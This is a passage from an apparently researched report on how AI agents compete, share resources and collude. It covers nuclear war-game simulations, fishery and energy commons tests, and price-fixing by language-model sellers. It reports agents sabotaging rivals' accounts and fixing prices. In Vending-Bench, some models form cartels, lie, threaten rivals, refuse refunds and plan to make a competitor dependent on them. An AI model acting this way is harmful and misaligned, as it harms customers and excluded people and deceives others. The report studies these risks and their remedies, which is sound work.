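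Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games. With a deadline, it won six of eight games against other models and used those weapons in every game. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. The samples are also small, and the paper had not passed peer review when Live Science reported on it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

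The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Every gain for one side was a loss for the other, so these rivals, unlike Climate and Food, had little to gain from cooperation. The lack of concessions may reflect Payne's scoring as much as the models' character.

### Are the models acting out a story?

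Payne based the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about that period, so they may have been continuing a familiar Cold War story instead of making decisions. Some of their reasoning supports this explanation. Payne described one leader as unpredictable, with a style of "bravado", and models playing that leader cited their unpredictable style as a reason for their moves. A player in another role justified escalating by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

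Payne accepts that the criticism is legitimate, but replies that each model played both states and kept its characteristic behaviour in both roles. He adds that the three models behaved very differently with the same material. This is good evidence that the Cold War setting didn't determine the outcome by itself, but it doesn't rule out role-playing, since different models could play the same part differently.

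Later experiments changed the setting and the task and produced very different results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) placed two nuclear-armed nations in a border crisis and let the models describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players set their own aims and avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead gave that side an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. They suspect that the objective, rather than a disposition in the models, caused the escalation, but they played only a few games and admit that they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

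Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested single decisions instead of long games. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios in many versions and asked what a named state should do. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model, and an actual strike in under 2 percent.

Part of the gap between this figure and Payne's 95 percent comes from what each study counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would include at least one. The rest may come from Payne's scoring, the different models or how each side reacts to the other over many turns.

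Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. According to the same team's review of earlier work, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, all of which escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion and much less when it emphasised norms.

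These results suggest that language models don't escalate at a fixed rate. They are consistent with the view that models take cues from their situation, which would also affect their behavior in a real dispute. If Climate's instructions read like the opening of a story about a ruthless rescuer of the planet, Climate might behave like that character while controlling real money.

### From assigned conflicts to Climate, Food and Ocean

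In the software test and Payne's games, the researchers built the conflict into the tasks. Climate, Food and Ocean's goals would only partly compete, so neither experiment can show how often the three systems would clash. However, League and Dawson's result suggests that an explicit objective can be enough to make a peaceful player aggressive, and all three systems would have explicit objectives. They might also have deadlines. A climate fund that tells its system to reach a target by 2035 would put it in a position a little like GPT-5.2's, with more and more reason to take risks if it falls behind.

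Payne's players chose a simulated nuclear strike from a list, whereas the software agents actually disabled accounts and stopped programs, though on test machines. The agents' behaviour is therefore harder to dismiss as storytelling, and it is stronger evidence that agents will sabotage each other if they have the means. Climate would not normally have administrator rights on Food's computers, but it would have money, lawyers and political contacts. Further experiments are needed to find out whether a model that locks out a rival would also try to bankrupt one.

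The truces may be even harder to reproduce. All three software agents were copies of one model, and Anthropic found in its conformity tests that copies of a model tend to make the same choices. If one copy is inclined to apologise and negotiate, the other two probably are as well. In a group of different models, which Anthropic did not test, one agent that refuses to settle is enough to prevent a truce.

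Payne's games suggest that the choice of model matters more than whether the players are identical. Claude playing against itself used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2 playing against itself lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games in different scenarios, so they are weak evidence. Claude won all three open-ended games against GPT-5.2, largely because GPT-5.2 held back. If Climate ran on a model that escalates and Food ran on one that shows restraint, Food might repeatedly give way, and the people who depend on it could lose their supply without any visible conflict.

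## Experiments: agents drawing on a shared resource

The software agents were in conflict because their program could end up in only one language. A fishery, by contrast, can supply every agent for years if together they don't take too much. It is a common resource, a limited stock that several agents can draw on and exhaust. They risk exhausting it because each agent gains by taking a little more, while the whole group bears the loss.

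### Five agents and one lake

The best-known test of language models on this problem is GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals the catches, and the agents can talk. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. The fishery collapses for good if the stock falls below 5 tonnes. A run lasts at most 12 months.

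If each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and double to 100, so the stock never shrinks. If each catches 12, only 40 tonnes remain, and they double to 80. A second month of the same catch leaves 20 tonnes, which double to 40. In the third month, the same catch would require 60 tonnes, which is more than the lake contains.

Now suppose one agent takes 12 tonnes and the other four take 10 each. The lake recovers to 96 tonnes, and the group must catch 4 tonnes less the next month to refill it. If all five share that cut equally, each loses 0.8 tonnes, but the greedy agent has already gained 2.

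Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all now long out of date, on the lake and on two equivalent problems involving a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for 12 months in 53 percent of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 percent, GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent, Qwen-110B in 20 percent and GPT-4 in 7 percent. The other models never did, and several used up the resource in the first month.

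Overuse of the resource rose by about 22 percent when Piatti and colleagues stopped the four most successful models from communicating. When the agents could talk, they agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable level in most conversations.

A prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" helped even more. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, so the sentence also gave agents the result of a calculation that many models got wrong. In a separate test, models deciding alone chose a sustainable catch at most 30 percent of the time. The improvement may therefore have come as much from giving agents the limit as from the moral reasoning.

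### Newer models, harder lakes

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models on a stricter version of the lake. Each agent needs 7 tonnes a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings together fall short. A full lake can supply 50 tonnes, more than the 35 that five agents need.

Even so, all five agents got through the 12 rounds without starvation in only 52.5 percent of runs. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and emptied the lake in fewer than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3's agents never caught more than the lake could replace, but some of them starved in every run. None of the eight models was among the most capable available in 2026, and five runs per model is a small sample.

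Success also depends on the payoffs. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four equal agents draw money from a shared pool that doubles each round. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o kept the pool going in every run, while o4-mini did so in 40 percent of runs. An agent gives up little by taking less in this game. Taking another $3 earns it one point but reduces its share of what remains by three-quarters of a point, a net gain of only a quarter of a point.

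Borah then let one agent choose last, after seeing what the others had taken. When this "boss" had the same upper limit as everyone else, survival rates fell by 53 percent on average across six models. When a "king" could take everything that remained, they fell by 77 percent. GPT-5 survived every run with a boss and none with a king. Results from equal agents may therefore be too optimistic a guide to Climate, Food and Ocean if one of them has far more money or faster access to the resource than the others.

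Scarcity makes restraint harder as well. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve and told each to maintain its own electricity service. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the group needed energy. When demand was 20 percent above the fastest possible refill rate, the agents' early requests averaged 21 percent above that rate, and the reserve ran down.

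Selfishness alone doesn't explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would have sustained the reserve if they valued service in the next round 95 percent as much as service now. The language models' choices looked more like those of much less patient agents, although they had been instructed to keep their service going over time.

### Does reasoning make agents more selfish?

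Some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that several early models of this kind contributed less to a common fund than ordinary models did.

Their experiment was a public-goods game, in which agents contribute to a shared resource instead of taking from it. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally. If all seven belong to one group, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each agent does better by keeping its own tokens and collecting a share of what the others contribute.

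Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free-rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The four ordinary models never free-rode. OpenAI's o1-mini did in 69 percent of cases and o1-preview in 51 percent. The rate for o3-mini ranged from 0 to 30 percent, depending on how much reasoning it used. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting come from single runs.

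This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differed in their training. Rehm ran a cleaner test by switching extended reasoning on and off in the same models, using a lake that couldn't feed all five agents. The agents could pass laws for their community. Reasoning raised the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. But runs with Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted only 2.8 rounds on average with reasoning, compared with 10.4 without it.

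In all 11 successful runs with reasoning, the agents survived by expelling members, which reduced the number they had to feed, so the successful groups were not clearly kinder. Reasoning seems to have helped them find and pass a solution that worked numerically, regardless of the harm to the members who had to leave.

The difference between reasoning and ordinary models may also be fading. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four one-round social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. All of them consistently refused to cooperate, with or without reasoning. Theory predicts this for self-interested agents that will never meet again, so the result is weak evidence of how the same models would manage a lake for years.

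### Exhausting a resource without hostility

The agents in the software dispute assumed that someone was obstructing them, but agents can ruin a shared system without any such suspicion. Anthropic found this when it asked several agents to manage jobs for a computer system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that requested a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

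To see why this happens, suppose ten agents compete for one place a second in a queue, and the system picks a request at random. If each agent sends one request a second, each has a 10 percent chance. If one agent sends 30 while the others still send one, its chance rises to 30/39, or 77 percent. If all ten send 30, each is back at 10 percent, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. No agent can then slow down alone without falling behind. This is conflict as this report uses the term, because each agent is trying to get its own job accepted, though none has to be hostile.

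Similar agents tend to make the same choices, which adds to the problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. When agents fish from a shared lake, this tendency can lead them to deplete it. If five unrelated agents each misjudge the right catch by about 2 tonnes, some guess too high and others too low, so their total is typically off by only about 4.5 tonnes. If five copies all make the same mistake, their errors add up to 10 tonnes.

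Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested agents that had to pick up different balls without communicating. With randomness switched off, two copies of a model reached for the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. They never finished the task. Labelling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels did not specify which agent should take which ball.

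Some randomness helps agents avoid choosing the same target, but its benefit is limited. If five agents choose independently from eight equally attractive targets, the chance that they all choose different ones is 7/8 × 6/8 × 5/8 × 4/8, or about 21 percent. Yuan and colleagues prove that agents choosing with the same probabilities can't do better than this in a single step. They instead have each agent work out a division of labour for the whole team and then take the part that matches its public role. Since the agents reason alike, they tend to arrive at the same division. In GovSim, agents using this method achieved a total gain of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another.

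Climate, Food and Ocean would have different instructions, so they would probably make the same choice at the same time less often than these copies. But if they ran on the same model and needed electricity from one grid during a heatwave, they might all reserve extra power at once. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents agree on rules in advance, but cautions that whether this works would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

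### Quotas, sanctions and contracts

Rehm's agents could make such rules for themselves. After each catch, they could propose laws written as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. The simulation enforced every law that passed. The most common proposals were quotas on each agent's catch. The table gives the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without starvation.

| | Lake can feed all five | Lake shrinks until it barely can't | Lake shrinks well below need |
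|---|---|---|---|
| **No laws** | 52.5% | 5% | 0% |
| **Laws by majority vote** | 75% | 5% | 2.5% |
| **Laws by vote, with a reserve of 100 units** | Not tested | Not tested | 27.5% |
| **Laws by one agent's decision** | Not tested | Not tested | 15% |

The rise from 52.5 to 75 percent is promising but uncertain, since it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank, laws made almost no difference. A reserve worked better because it changed the resources available to the agents. In 10 of the 11 successful runs with a reserve, all five agents survived by sharing it. Similarly, money set aside for compensation might help Climate and Food more than another rule about who gets the land.

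Without a reserve, a group on the poorest lake could survive only by becoming smaller. The agents often drafted laws to expel members but seldom passed them. Rehm varied what voters saw of one such law. They approved it 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had not overlooked it.

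Procedural rules also affected the votes. When Rehm told the agents that an expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the removed agent would not survive reduced support by only 10 points. Plans to close a fishery rarely list the families who will have to move. The votes are weak evidence about such plans, since the agents were voting on other agents rather than people, but they give a reason to require that the plans name these families and give them a hearing.

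The effect of sanctions is harder to judge. In the public-goods game, agents could join a group whose members could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. Three of the four ordinary models chose this group more than 97 percent of the time and contributed generously. But sanctions may not have caused the generosity, because the agents that chose this group may already have been inclined to cooperate. The models also mostly rewarded each other, whereas people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded. It is therefore unclear how the models would respond to an agent that kept refusing to contribute.

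Tewolde and colleagues compared repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts as remedies. Contracts and mediators worked best. A mediator is a trusted third party that acts for the agents that delegate their decisions to it, and it can make its cooperation conditional on the other agents delegating too. Repeated play was much less effective when agents kept meeting new partners.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose that in the land game from the start of the report, Climate and Food sign a contract under which an agent that grabs alone pays the other 3 of its 5 points. If the other agent shares, grabbing now brings only 2 points, while sharing brings 3. If the other agent grabs, sharing brings 3 points, while grabbing brings 1. Sharing is therefore the better choice in both cases. In the game the payment is automatic, but real agents would need a court or a deposit to enforce it.

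### Negotiating over the climate

The atmosphere is a shared resource too, because it can absorb only a limited amount of greenhouse gas without dangerous warming. RICE-N, a simulator introduced in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022), divides an invented world into regions, each of which is an agent. *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (Dai, 2023) describes a version with 27 regions. The agents are reinforcement learners, not language models. They repeat the simulation many times and adjust their choices according to the results.

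Each step represents about five years. The regions first negotiate, then decide how much to save, how much to cut their emissions, what to trade and what tariffs to charge. Their economies produce output and emissions, and the resulting warming affects every region.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two sets of negotiating rules. Under bilateral negotiation, each region tells every other region what emission cut it promises and what cut it wants in return. Each region must then make the largest cut in any deal it has accepted, so a region that accepts one deal at 20 percent and another at 35 percent must cut by 35 percent. A region that rejects every proposal doesn't have to cut its emissions.

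The alternative is a climate club. In the version the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015, members agree on a common level of effort and charge tariffs on imports from outsiders to make staying out expensive. According to the survey, the two sets of rules produce materially different levels of climate damage and economic performance in the same simulated economy. People who design a forum for Climate, Food and Ocean would therefore influence the outcome even if they couldn't change the systems' goals.

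RICE-N leaves out much that matters in real negotiations. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) calls the simulator valuable but recommends adding social factors and groups other than governments. Each region in RICE-N is a single agent, so the simulator can't represent a government losing an election over fuel prices.

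### When agents want different things from the lake

In nearly all of these tests, every agent has the same kind of objective, which is to get fish, electricity, tokens or prosperity for itself. Climate, Food and Ocean, however, would measure success in different units.

Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had fished together for three months. They told the newcomer to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average gain per agent fell by almost half. In one run, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less, which suggests that an established group can sometimes restrain an agent with a different goal.

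*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mixed agents with collective and selfish instructions in much larger groups. Each model wrote its strategy as a program before play began. When successful strategies spread through the population, selfish ones came to dominate the larger groups and left all agents with poor results. But the selfish and collective agents valued the same kind of payoff and differed only in whose payoffs they counted.

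The problem would change if one agent wanted fish left in the water. Suppose Food wants to catch as many tonnes as possible from GovSim's lake, and Ocean wants as many tonnes as possible to remain after each catch. Both want to keep the total catch from exceeding 50 tonnes, because a larger catch would shrink the stock and reduce Food's future catches. Below 50 tonnes, their interests are opposed. Each tonne Food gives up leaves one more for Ocean, but Food gains nothing because the lake refills to 100 tonnes anyway. The two systems could therefore agree quickly on a quota that prevents collapse and still disagree about how much of it Food should use.

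Food and Ocean could end that argument at someone else's expense. If village boats take 20 of the 50 tonnes and sell them as pet food, which doesn't count toward Food's measure, the two agents can ban the boats and split those 20 tonnes. Food catches 10 tonnes more, 10 tonnes more stay in the lake, and the villagers lose their income. None of these experiments includes people who depend on the lake but have no say in how the agents run it.

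## Experiments: price-fixing in simulated markets

Researchers have studied price-fixing more than any other kind of collusion between AI systems. Sellers' goals conflict because they often compete for the same customers, yet a cartel raises every seller's profit at the expense of customers, who had no part in the arrangement. The harm is also easy to measure in a simulation, because the experimenter sets the costs and the demand and can calculate the price that competition would produce. In real markets, such as those for fuel or rental housing, investigators have to estimate that price.

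### What a cartel costs its customers

Many of these experiments use a market from a 2020 study by the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues. In the basic version, two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. A product with price *p* has an appeal of *e*^((2 − *p*)/0.25), and buying nothing has an appeal of 1. Customers divide among the three options in proportion to each option's appeal. For 100 customers a round, the formula gives these results.

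| | Price | Units sold by each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | $1.47 | 47 | $22.30 |
| **Cartel** | $1.92 | 36 | $33.70 |
| **One seller undercuts the cartel** | $1.66 against $1.92 | 62 against 22 | $41.20 against $20.10 |

When both sellers charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing only its own price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge $1.92. Raising the price from $1.47 to $1.92 earns the sellers about $23 more per round in total and costs customers about $39, counting both the higher price and the purchases they give up. A seller can increase its profit for one round by undercutting the cartel, so the high price lasts only if something deters undercutting, such as later punishment.

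### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

Calvano and his colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning algorithm, which starts with no information about the market. The algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation, defined as the pair of prices from the previous round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks another at random. It then adjusts the estimate for the price it charged towards the profit it just earned plus the value of the new situation.

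Suppose both sellers charge $1.92 and count next round's profit at 90 percent of this round's. Keeping that price forever is worth 33.7/0.1 = $337. Undercutting looks better early in training, when the rival's prices are mostly random. Later, the rival may have learned to answer a cut with a cut. If the situation after a cut is then worth only $320, undercutting is worth 41.2 + 0.9 × 320 = $329. Its estimate drops below $337, and the algorithm keeps its price high. (The $320 is invented.)

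To test whether their trained algorithms punished price cuts, Calvano and his colleagues forced one to undercut the other for a single round. The other then lowered its price, and both prices rose again over the next several rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) credits this test with making the study a landmark for competition policy, because the response looked like the punishment that holds human cartels together. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning sellers can learn an even harsher rule, in which one price cut ends the collusion permanently.

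The test is not conclusive, however. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* recounts later research which found that the same pattern of price cut and recovery can come from strategies that aren't punishment schemes. To rule this out, a researcher would have to check every way a seller could deviate. That is feasible with two possible prices, where a seller that remembers one round has only 16 strategies, but with 15 prices it has more than 10^264. Simpler algorithms that cannot punish a rival have also ended up with high prices, and one proposed explanation is that the sellers' estimates are wrong in the same way at the same time. Customers pay too much in either case, but an authority looking for threats between the sellers might find none.

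Critics also object that the training was too slow to matter. Q-learning algorithms need hundreds of thousands to millions of rounds to learn to collude. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take about 1,370 years to complete 500,000 rounds. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued in 2022 that no firm plans on such a timescale, and that the result depends on both firms choosing the same kind of algorithm. Q-learning sellers also adapt so closely to the rival they trained with that a new rival can disrupt the collusion.

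### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained, which mostly answers the objection about training time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the simulated market that Calvano and his colleagues had used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The agents saw both sellers' prices and their own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and wrote plans for themselves to read in the next round. They couldn't send messages, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the rival was a computer.

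Fish and colleagues instructed all the agents to maximise long-run profit, using two versions of the prompt. In the first, they repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged risky experiments and noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither version mentioned cooperation. In 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were substantially higher with the first version, sometimes above even the cartel price, and total profits were close to the maximum.

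The agents' written plans suggest that one reason was worry about price wars. Of some 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues then reset the runs to an early round about 3,000 times, each time replacing an agent's plan with a sentence that warned against a price war. The agents set substantially higher prices after this change. The researchers also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, in case these contradicted the new plan, so the warning was not the only change. The result still suggests that the worry affects prices, but the agents rarely expressed it on their own, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

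Fish and colleagues found that the GPT-4 results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that recent models of similar ability differ widely in their tendency to collude. In its markets with a mix of models, the model that set the high price earned the least of the three collusive models. Its partners charged a few cents less, and once prices had settled, it responded to only about one in five new price cuts. Prices can apparently stay high even if most undercutting goes unpunished.

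### With and without a private channel

In August 2026 Anthropic published a pricing test with groups of three to eight agents. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Agents that could exchange private messages began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to discuss who would cover which niches. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

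When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic regards this as collusion too, though matching alone doesn't prove it. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition, but those prices would be much lower. In its post, Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above wholesale. The private agreements are clearer evidence because the agents stated their purpose.

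Anthropic attributes the loss of competition to the agents' similarity, but similarity can also ruin cooperation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models bought and sold metal. Each lot was worth $80 to the seller and $100 to the buyer, so any price in between benefited both. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could write to each other. Groups of different models did not always collude less than groups of copies of the same model.

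### Vending machines on one street

Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, gives an AI agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at one location. According to TechFeed, the agents can email each other, trade goods and transfer money, and they know that their rivals are AI systems but not which models.

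Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reproduces an email in which Claude invited Gemini 3 Pro to join a group of operators who were already discussing prices. Claude suggested $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. In its private reasoning, it planned to send this invitation before it checked its bank balance.

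Anderson adds that Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour to two parts of the training, one that taught business skills and one that taught the model to withstand hostile agents. It left both out when it trained Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. It no longer showed their deception and attempts to gain power, but it also earned less. The next model, Claude Fable 5, reversed some of this progress. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. In one case it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

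Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because training that rewards profit against hostile rivals could reinforce any profitable tactic. But successive models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the change came from omitting this training. Opus 4.8 continued to fix prices without it, so the training can't be the only cause of the cartels.

The agreements were often weak. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece's (2026) summary of TechCrunch's account, Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15 and then immediately charged $2.14. If each would have sold 100 bottles at the agreed price, and all customers bought from the cheapest machine, charging one cent less would raise Sol's sales to 300 bottles and its profit from $65 to $192. Sol finished the round with about $7,400, ahead of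 Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

Agents could email the simulated location's management, but the mailbox only received messages. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* points out that reporting a problem isn't oversight if the report can't change the outcome. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how these models would behave if a complaint led to an investigation.

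### One model advising both sellers

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) shows mathematically how collusion could develop without messages, threats or even a separate agent for each seller. Two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and both follow its advice. If both charge the high price, each earns 2*r*, where *r* is between 1 and 2. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 2 + *r* and the other earns *r*. With *r* = 1.5, these profits are 3, 2, 3.5 and 1.5, so a seller earns more by charging the low price whatever its rival does.

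In each round, the model leans towards high prices with probability *θ*, its propensity, and otherwise towards low ones. This leaning is the same for both sellers, but each seller's advice matches it with probability *ρ*, the output fidelity, and errors are independent between sellers. From time to time, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' results. If high-price advice has earned more on average than low-price advice, *θ* rises, and otherwise it falls.

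The effect of fidelity is easiest to see when *θ* is 0.5 and *r* is 1.5.

| Output fidelity | Chance that the rival gets the same advice | Average profit after high-price advice | Average profit after low-price advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | 58% | 2.37 | 2.63 |
| **0.9** | 82% | 2.73 | 2.27 |

At a fidelity of 0.9, a seller that gets high-price advice usually has a rival that got the same advice, so charging high prices seems profitable. Either seller would still earn more by ignoring the advice and undercutting the other. Retraining doesn't account for this because it compares the average results of the two kinds of advice, not what one seller would have earned by changing its price alone.

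Cao and Hu prove that the outcome changes at a critical fidelity of

*ρ*<sub>c</sub> = (1 + √((2 − *r*)/*r*))/2.

For *r* = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.79. Below it, the model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, the result depends on the model's starting propensity. At a fidelity of 0.9, a propensity that starts below about 0.08 falls to zero, while one that starts higher settles at about 0.92. At that level, each seller charges the high price in roughly 84 percent of rounds, and the occasional low prices make the collusion harder to detect.

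Sellers have ordinary reasons to want high fidelity, and they commonly turn down the randomness in a model's answers to make its prices consistent and easy to explain. Infrequent retraining adds to the risk if the model already leans far enough towards high prices, because averaging results over a long period makes a lucky run of low prices less likely to shift the model away from them.

Cao and Hu's model depends on strong assumptions, including that the provider learns what the sellers earned and that its advice leans the same way for both sellers in every round. Sellers with different data and instructions might receive much less similar advice, which fits the finding in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that different data weakened collusion. Retraining can't explain the high prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, who kept their agents' queries out of the models' training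 data. Nobody has yet shown that deployed models come to collude in the way Cao and Hu describe.

### Penalties, warnings and other remedies

*Institutional AI* compares a written ban on collusion with enforced rules. Its sellers sell in a Cournot market, where they choose quantities instead of prices and the price falls as the total quantity rises. When there are several products, sellers can collude by dividing them up. Suppose there are two products that cost nothing to make, and the price of each is 12 minus the total quantity of that product. If two sellers compete in both products, each seller makes 4 units of each product, the price is 4, and each seller earns 32. If each seller takes one product for itself, it makes 6 units, the price is 6, and it earns 36.

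The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements, using six pairings of models. Without any rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a written prohibition to the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce collusion. The third arrangement gave the agents published rules listing penalties and ways to return to good standing. One program checked public market results for signs of collusion, and another applied the penalties and recorded them in a log that nobody could alter. Severe collusion fell to 5 of the 90 runs (5.6 percent). The programs never changed the agents' decisions, so the drop came from how the agents responded to the rules and penalties.

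A written ban had a large effect in another study, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. In its pricing experiments, two sellers that valued future profits ended up charging 29 percent less than the competitive price when their instructions forbade collusion. Customers benefit from this in the short run, but the sellers made almost no profit, so the ban did not simply restore normal competition. The two studies used different markets, models and wording, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Anto and Vazquez likewise found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that the most effective form of supervision varied from model to model.

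*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reviews several other remedies. Agents can pay a deposit that they lose if caught being dishonest, or a monitor can restrict their messages. One seller can also break up algorithmic collusion by using a "no-regret" strategy, which over time earns at least about as much as the best single fixed price would have. Adding another seller tends to help, but not every time. All of these remedies act while collusion is forming. The paper's own experiments start with sellers that are already colluding, and it finds that their collusion can outlast both the removal of the original incentive and the replacement of a partner.

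### How far sellers resemble Climate, Food and Ocean

The agents overcharged customers, although no experimenter had instructed them to, because higher prices raised their profits and the customers' losses did not count against them. Climate, Food and Ocean would have a similar gap in their objectives, since their measures leave out people's homes and incomes. The market experiments are therefore relevant evidence that agents will adopt a joint arrangement that harms outsiders without anyone suggesting it.

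These experiments are much weaker evidence that agents with unlike goals would find such an arrangement. Sellers all want money, they can see each other's prices, and price floors are familiar from a great deal of business writing. To arrive at the fisheries plan, Ocean would have to work out that an empty coast can store carbon for Climate and hold fish farms for Food. Dividing up products in a Cournot market is a little closer to that plan, because each seller takes something different, but both still measure their gains in profit.

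The experiments may also understate how stable collusion would be among these three systems, because none of them would have a reason to break a plan that raises all their measures. Sol's one-cent price cut is a better guide to deals that depend on side payments, such as one that compensates Food for agreeing.

Penalties would also be harder to apply. The programs in the Cournot experiment could check market data for collusion because economists know what competition between sellers should look like. No similar standard exists for how much of a coast three AI systems should close to fishing. To penalise harmful plans automatically, people would first have to decide which losses count, such as families forced to move, and how to measure them.

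## Experiments: agents that converge on a shared plan

Agents have also come to act together in experiments outside markets, by reasoning in similar ways, copying each other, learning that following a rule didn't benefit them, or openly agreeing to break it.

### Similar agents, similar choices

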